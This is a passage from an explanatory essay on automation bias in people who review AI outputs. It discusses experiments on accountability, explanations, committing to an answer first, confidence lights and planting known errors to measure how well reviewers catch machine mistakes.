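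Pairs of students did no better than students working alone. In each pair, one flew the aircraft while the other helped to monitor it and worked through multiplication problems. A partner with no other task might have caught more, but few offices have someone free to do only that. Skitka also cites research on social loafing, the tendency to work less hard when others share a task. Her pairs watched the same screen together, so the result isn't direct evidence against the AI Act's rule that two people must verify a biometric match separately.

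### Making people answer for their decisions

In Skitka's earlier experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether giving that responsibility back would help, and found that students made fewer of these errors when they expected to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability had made no significant difference to the professional pilots whom Mosier and colleagues tested, perhaps because pilots already answer for their flying at work.

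*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. Accountable students may have relied less on the poor aid. But the difference would also disappear if accountability made students with the better aid ignore its correct advice, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that accountable reviewers are more accurate.

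The effect of accountability depends partly on which decisions a reviewer must justify. The Polish counsellors had to justify changing a profile but not accepting one, which gave them a reason to accept. If the benefits office instead questioned its clerk only about wrongful refusals, she would have a reason to grant doubtful claims. To encourage accuracy, the office would have to ask about a sample of both the machine outputs she accepted and those she overrode, and give her enough time and authority to act on what she finds.

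Payment may work in a similar way to accountability. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told half of their 192 participants about a possible £6 bonus for questioning a chatbot well. The offer had no significant effect. Participants could earn the bonus only if another AI model, by imitating their conversation, improved its score on 72 other questions by at least 10 percentage points, and nobody earned it. Shaw and Nave had more success when they paid for each right answer and gave immediate feedback. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but a reviewer is more likely to respond to a reward she can connect with the decision she is making.

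### Explanations

Explanations are meant to let a reviewer judge whether an output rests on good reasons, but a wrong output can also come with a convincing explanation. The clerk's screen shows "income above the limit" whether the claimant earns too much or the program has misread an insurance payout.

*Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) tested a card showing an AI's assessment of a patient's voice and the reasons given for it. The 32 throat specialists classified each case without the card and then with it, and their accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8%. Some of that gain could have come from looking at each case twice, because there was no control group that did so without the card. The AI's reasons were unverified. The paper also cites research in other settings in which explanations made people accept more recommendations, correct or not,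 and failed to protect clinicians from a biased model's errors.

An explanation is more useful if it makes the output easier to check. Suppose the screen shows "income above the limit: see the payment on 14 March" and a click opens the bank statement at that line. The clerk can see within a minute that the payment came from an insurer. In the earlier calculation, checking a program that was right 99% of the time took 5 minutes and saved only 1.4 on average, so it was not worth doing. If the link cuts the time to 1 minute and she still finds 70% of the errors, checking becomes worthwhile.

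The link leads the clerk to the evidence the program used, and perhaps away from evidence it overlooked. She would find the insurance payout quickly, but the link would not help her notice that the lease and the form give different addresses.

The office could also change what the program puts on the screen. Citing Parasuraman and Manzey's review, Jovchevski and colleagues report that automation bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the person's analysis. The benefits program could list the payments it had counted as income and leave the clerk to decide whether to grant the claim. She would then have no recommendation to copy, but she would work more slowly and might do worse on claims where the program is more accurate than she is.

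Help with checking may not be enough if it comes from the machine being checked. In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people long answers written by OpenAI's GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. Half also received guidance from the same model on how to do the research, but it gave no overall advantage. People in both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues connect this with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A clerk who opens a file hoping to confirm a refusal could likewise become more confident in a wrong decision.

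### Arguments for both answers

One way to counter confirmation bias is to make people consider the opposite answer. Recchia and colleagues tested this in their first experiment. Their research was part of work on scalable oversight, the study of how people can reliably check AI systems that know more than they do.

Each of the 192 participants faced four hard questions with two possible answers, on medicine, two areas of law, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first answered alone, then questioned a chatbot for as long as they liked and gave a final answer. They knew the chatbot was right most of the time but not always. It answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Before questioning it, half of the participants read two arguments it had written, one for each possible answer.

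People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after questioning the chatbot, which was right 75% of the time. Those who had read both arguments moved about a third less towards the chatbot's answer, measured in log-odds, and were more accurate when it was wrong. But reading the arguments gave no significant benefit across all the questions. Readers' stated probabilities were slightly further from the truth, with an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.376, compared with 0.329 for people who had not read the arguments.

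The arguments seem to have made people more cautious about the chatbot in general. Recchia and colleagues found no clear sign that the arguments increased people's resistance to its wrong answers more than to its right ones. The gain on wrong answers is also less certain than the other results, because it comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned.

The researchers also examined how people came to reject a wrong answer. Each of the 192 participants was given one question that the chatbot had earlier got wrong, and 72 answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases, the chatbot supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people drew out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from several lines of questioning, or both. By that count, only about a fifth of all participants exposed the error by questioning the chatbot well. A clerk with the bank statement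 should find it easier, because the participants had no case file to compare the chatbot's answers with.

### Committing to an answer first

Cognitive forcing makes reviewers commit to their own answer, or pause to reason, before they can accept the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that it can reduce over-reliance on AI. The hope is that a reviewer who has already worked through the evidence will use the machine's answer to refine her judgement rather than start from it.

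Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the technique on 48 physicians and final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before hearing each recording. The others gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs.

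All the participants had read that the AI was 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers set its answers to get worse during the experiment. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, then 50%, and finally none. In the last block, the picture also came from a different recording than the sound, as a further hint that something had gone wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's did not help overall. In the last block, participants who committed first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. That gap may be partly chance, because each group had 24 people and their scores varied widely. An approximate 95% interval for the gap runs from 2 points in favour of committing first to 27 points against.

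The AI was always wrong in the last block, so anyone who gave a wrong answer there had agreed with it. The false approval rate was therefore about 48% among people who had first answered alone and 35% among the others. Both groups would have made some of these errors without the AI, but people who answered alone first were more accurate before seeing the AI's advice than after.

The participants also rejected some of the AI's right answers. In the first block, the AI gave nine right answers and one wrong one. Participants averaged about 8.1 right answers out of 10, fewer than the 9 they would have got by copying the AI. They must have overruled nearly 10% of its right answers if nobody caught its mistake, and about 21% if everybody did.

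Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the participants came to doubt themselves more than the AI. Their confidence in their first answers fell during the experiment, although those answers did not become less accurate. Their trust in the AI fell more slowly. Only 12.5% mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked about changes in the system.

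Deferring was partly reasonable given what the participants had read. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time alone, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 27 of every 100 recordings, and the AI will be right in 24 of those, so the physician should usually defer. But if the AI is always wrong, they will disagree on 75 of every 100. That increase is strong evidence that one of them has become much worse, but few participants seem to have drawn the right conclusion from it.

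The first answer may therefore be more useful as a record. If a hospital records what each physician decided before seeing the AI's output, someone comparing many physicians' records could notice a sudden rise in disagreement with the AI that no single physician has recognised. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect faults, because they can monitor many cases at once. The benefits office could also send disputed claims to a second clerk, as in the procedure Berger and colleagues simulated, instead of asking the first clerk to resolve her own disagreement with the program. The first clerk's initial answers would also show how accurate she is without the program.

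The experiment has clear limits. Participants had only the recordings and a few facts about each patient, and the AI failed far faster than most real systems would. Everyone completed the blocks in the same order, and the mismatched pictures make it hard to tell what caused the results in the last block. Schlicker and colleagues add that committing to an answer first takes longer but may help physicians keep their skills, an effect the experiment was too short to measure.

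### Accuracy figures and traffic lights

A reminder might work better if it changed from case to case. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a reminder in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had trained in using AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

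Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests, and a coloured light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the colour depends on three language models' average confidence in the recommendation. The light is red if that average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it is 100%, and orange if it is in between.

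Physicians with the lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Reviewers gave the scores without knowing which group each physician was in. This is the most encouraging recent result for any change to the screen, but the interval is wide, so the true benefit could be small.

Because the score covers all six cases, it can't show how much of the benefit came from rejecting wrong recommendations and how much from accepting right ones with more confidence. The physicians also received the accuracy figure and the lights together, so we can't separate their effects.

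The lights gave the physicians a second opinion from three models, so a physician could have scored higher just by following the colours, without becoming more vigilant. That would still improve her decisions, but it would leave her exposed to errors that the models share. One of the three was GPT-5.1, which also produced the recommendations. If the benefits office used three programs that had all learned to count insurance payouts as income, the clerk would see a green light on the refusals caused by that error, which are the ones she most needs to check.

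The lights would also be less informative in an office where errors are rare. Suppose they turn red for 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. In the trial, where half of the recommendations were wrong, eight out of nine red lights would have marked an error. With a program that gets 10 of 1,000 claims wrong, the clerk would see about 107 red lights, and only 8 of them would mark an error. She would still find far more errors by opening those 107 files than by opening 107 at random. But after finding nothing wrong in most of them, she may begin to ignore the red lights.

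### Reflection machines and defeaters

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two tools that create "epistemic friction", meaning that they deliberately make a machine's output harder to accept. A reflection machine prompts the reviewer to reconsider her decision before she makes it. For example, it could prompt the clerk to identify the document that supports the refusal. A defeater gives her a reason to doubt the output, for instance that the bank statement shows the supposed monthly income only once.

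The tools suit different failures. A defeater could help a clerk who has not opened the bank statement, because it shows her the contrary evidence. A clerk who has read the statement and still defers to the machine already has that evidence, so asking her to write down what the statement shows and why she is setting it aside might do more to change her mind.

Jovchevski and colleagues predict that the tools will reduce both forms of automation bias, but they have not measured this effect. The closest evidence comes from similar remedies. Recchia and colleagues' opposing arguments, which worked somewhat like defeaters, helped when the chatbot was wrong but did not improve overall accuracy. Skitka's "Verify" prompt, a crude request to reflect, had no effect.

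A good defeater is also hard to produce. If the benefits program could detect that the insurance payout appeared only once, it could have reached the right verdict itself. The doubt therefore has to come from another program or a person. General doubts are easier to write, but they apply equally to correct verdicts, so when the program is accurate they could lead reviewers to make more errors than they correct.

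### Planting errors to measure the reviewer

An office that adopts any of these remedies needs to know whether the remedy works on its own staff. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), an essay on the heart-sound experiment, recommends planting known errors, as Mitchell and colleagues do, and then setting thresholds at which the machine must hand the decision over.

The number of planted errors determines how much the office learns. If the clerk approves a share *b* of *n* planted errors, an approximate 95% interval for her true false approval rate is:

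*b* ± 1.96 × √(*b*(1 − *b*) ÷ *n*)

Suppose the office plants 50 errors and she approves 15 of them, or 30%. The square root of 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 50 is about 0.065, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of about 13 percentage points. Her true rate probably lies between 17% and 43%. The table shows how the interval narrows when she approves 30% of a larger number of planted errors.

| Planted errors | Errors approved | 95% interval for the false approval rate |
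|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 10% to 50% |
| 50 | 15 | 17% to 43% |
| 100 | 30 | 21% to 39% |
| 320 | 96 | 25% to 35% |

Even the interval from 50 errors may be precise enough for a claimant. If the program is right 90% of the time and the clerk approves 95% of its right verdicts, between about 95% and 98% of the verdicts she approves are right. The interval is less useful for judging a remedy. If training lowered the share of errors she approves from 30% to 20%, an audit of 50 errors before and 50 after could easily miss the change.

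The formula doesn't work when the clerk approves none of the planted errors, because the margin is then zero. In that case the highest plausible false approval rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), where *n* is the number of planted errors. A clerk who catches all of 10 planted errors could still have a rate as high as about 26%. If she catches all of 50, the limit is about 6%.

An office with ten clerks could plant five errors in each queue to reach 50. That would give a rough catch rate for the office but almost no information about any one clerk. If the clerks' catch rates differ a lot, the true interval for the office will also be wider than the one the formula gives.

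Measuring how often the clerk rejects correct verdicts takes more work when the program is very accurate. A program that is 99% accurate makes 100 errors in 10,000 claims. If the clerk corrects 70 of them, she must reverse fewer than 70 of the 9,900 correct verdicts, or about 0.7%, to do more good than harm. To be reasonably sure of this, the office would have to see her approve about 420 verdicts known to be correct without rejecting any. Having a senior colleague re-decide every claim on which she overrode the program would take less work, since there are far fewer of those. The office could then count how many of her overrides were mistakes.

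### How reviewers may adapt

Planted errors can change the behaviour they are meant to measure. If the program is wrong on one claim in a hundred and the office plants another error in every hundred, the clerk encounters twice as many errors. Since rare errors are harder to spot, she may catch a larger share of them during the audit than usual. The office can reduce this effect by planting errors less often, but at one a day, planting 50 would take ten working weeks.

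Clerks may also learn to recognise the planted claims. A claim built from an old file might contain an outdated form or name a claimant whom a clerk remembers, and clerks who notice will warn their colleagues. If clerks believe that the office cares only about missed errors, they may protect themselves by rejecting more verdicts, including right ones. The office could detect this by also planting verdicts it knows are right, provided that clerks can't recognise those either.

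Some adaptation would be welcome, because a clerk who knows that any claim might be a test may open more files and so catch more of the program's own mistakes. The office could check this by announcing the audit to only half of its clerks for a few months. Someone who had not seen the program's verdicts would then re-decide a random sample of the claims each group had approved, and the office would compare how many errors had got through.
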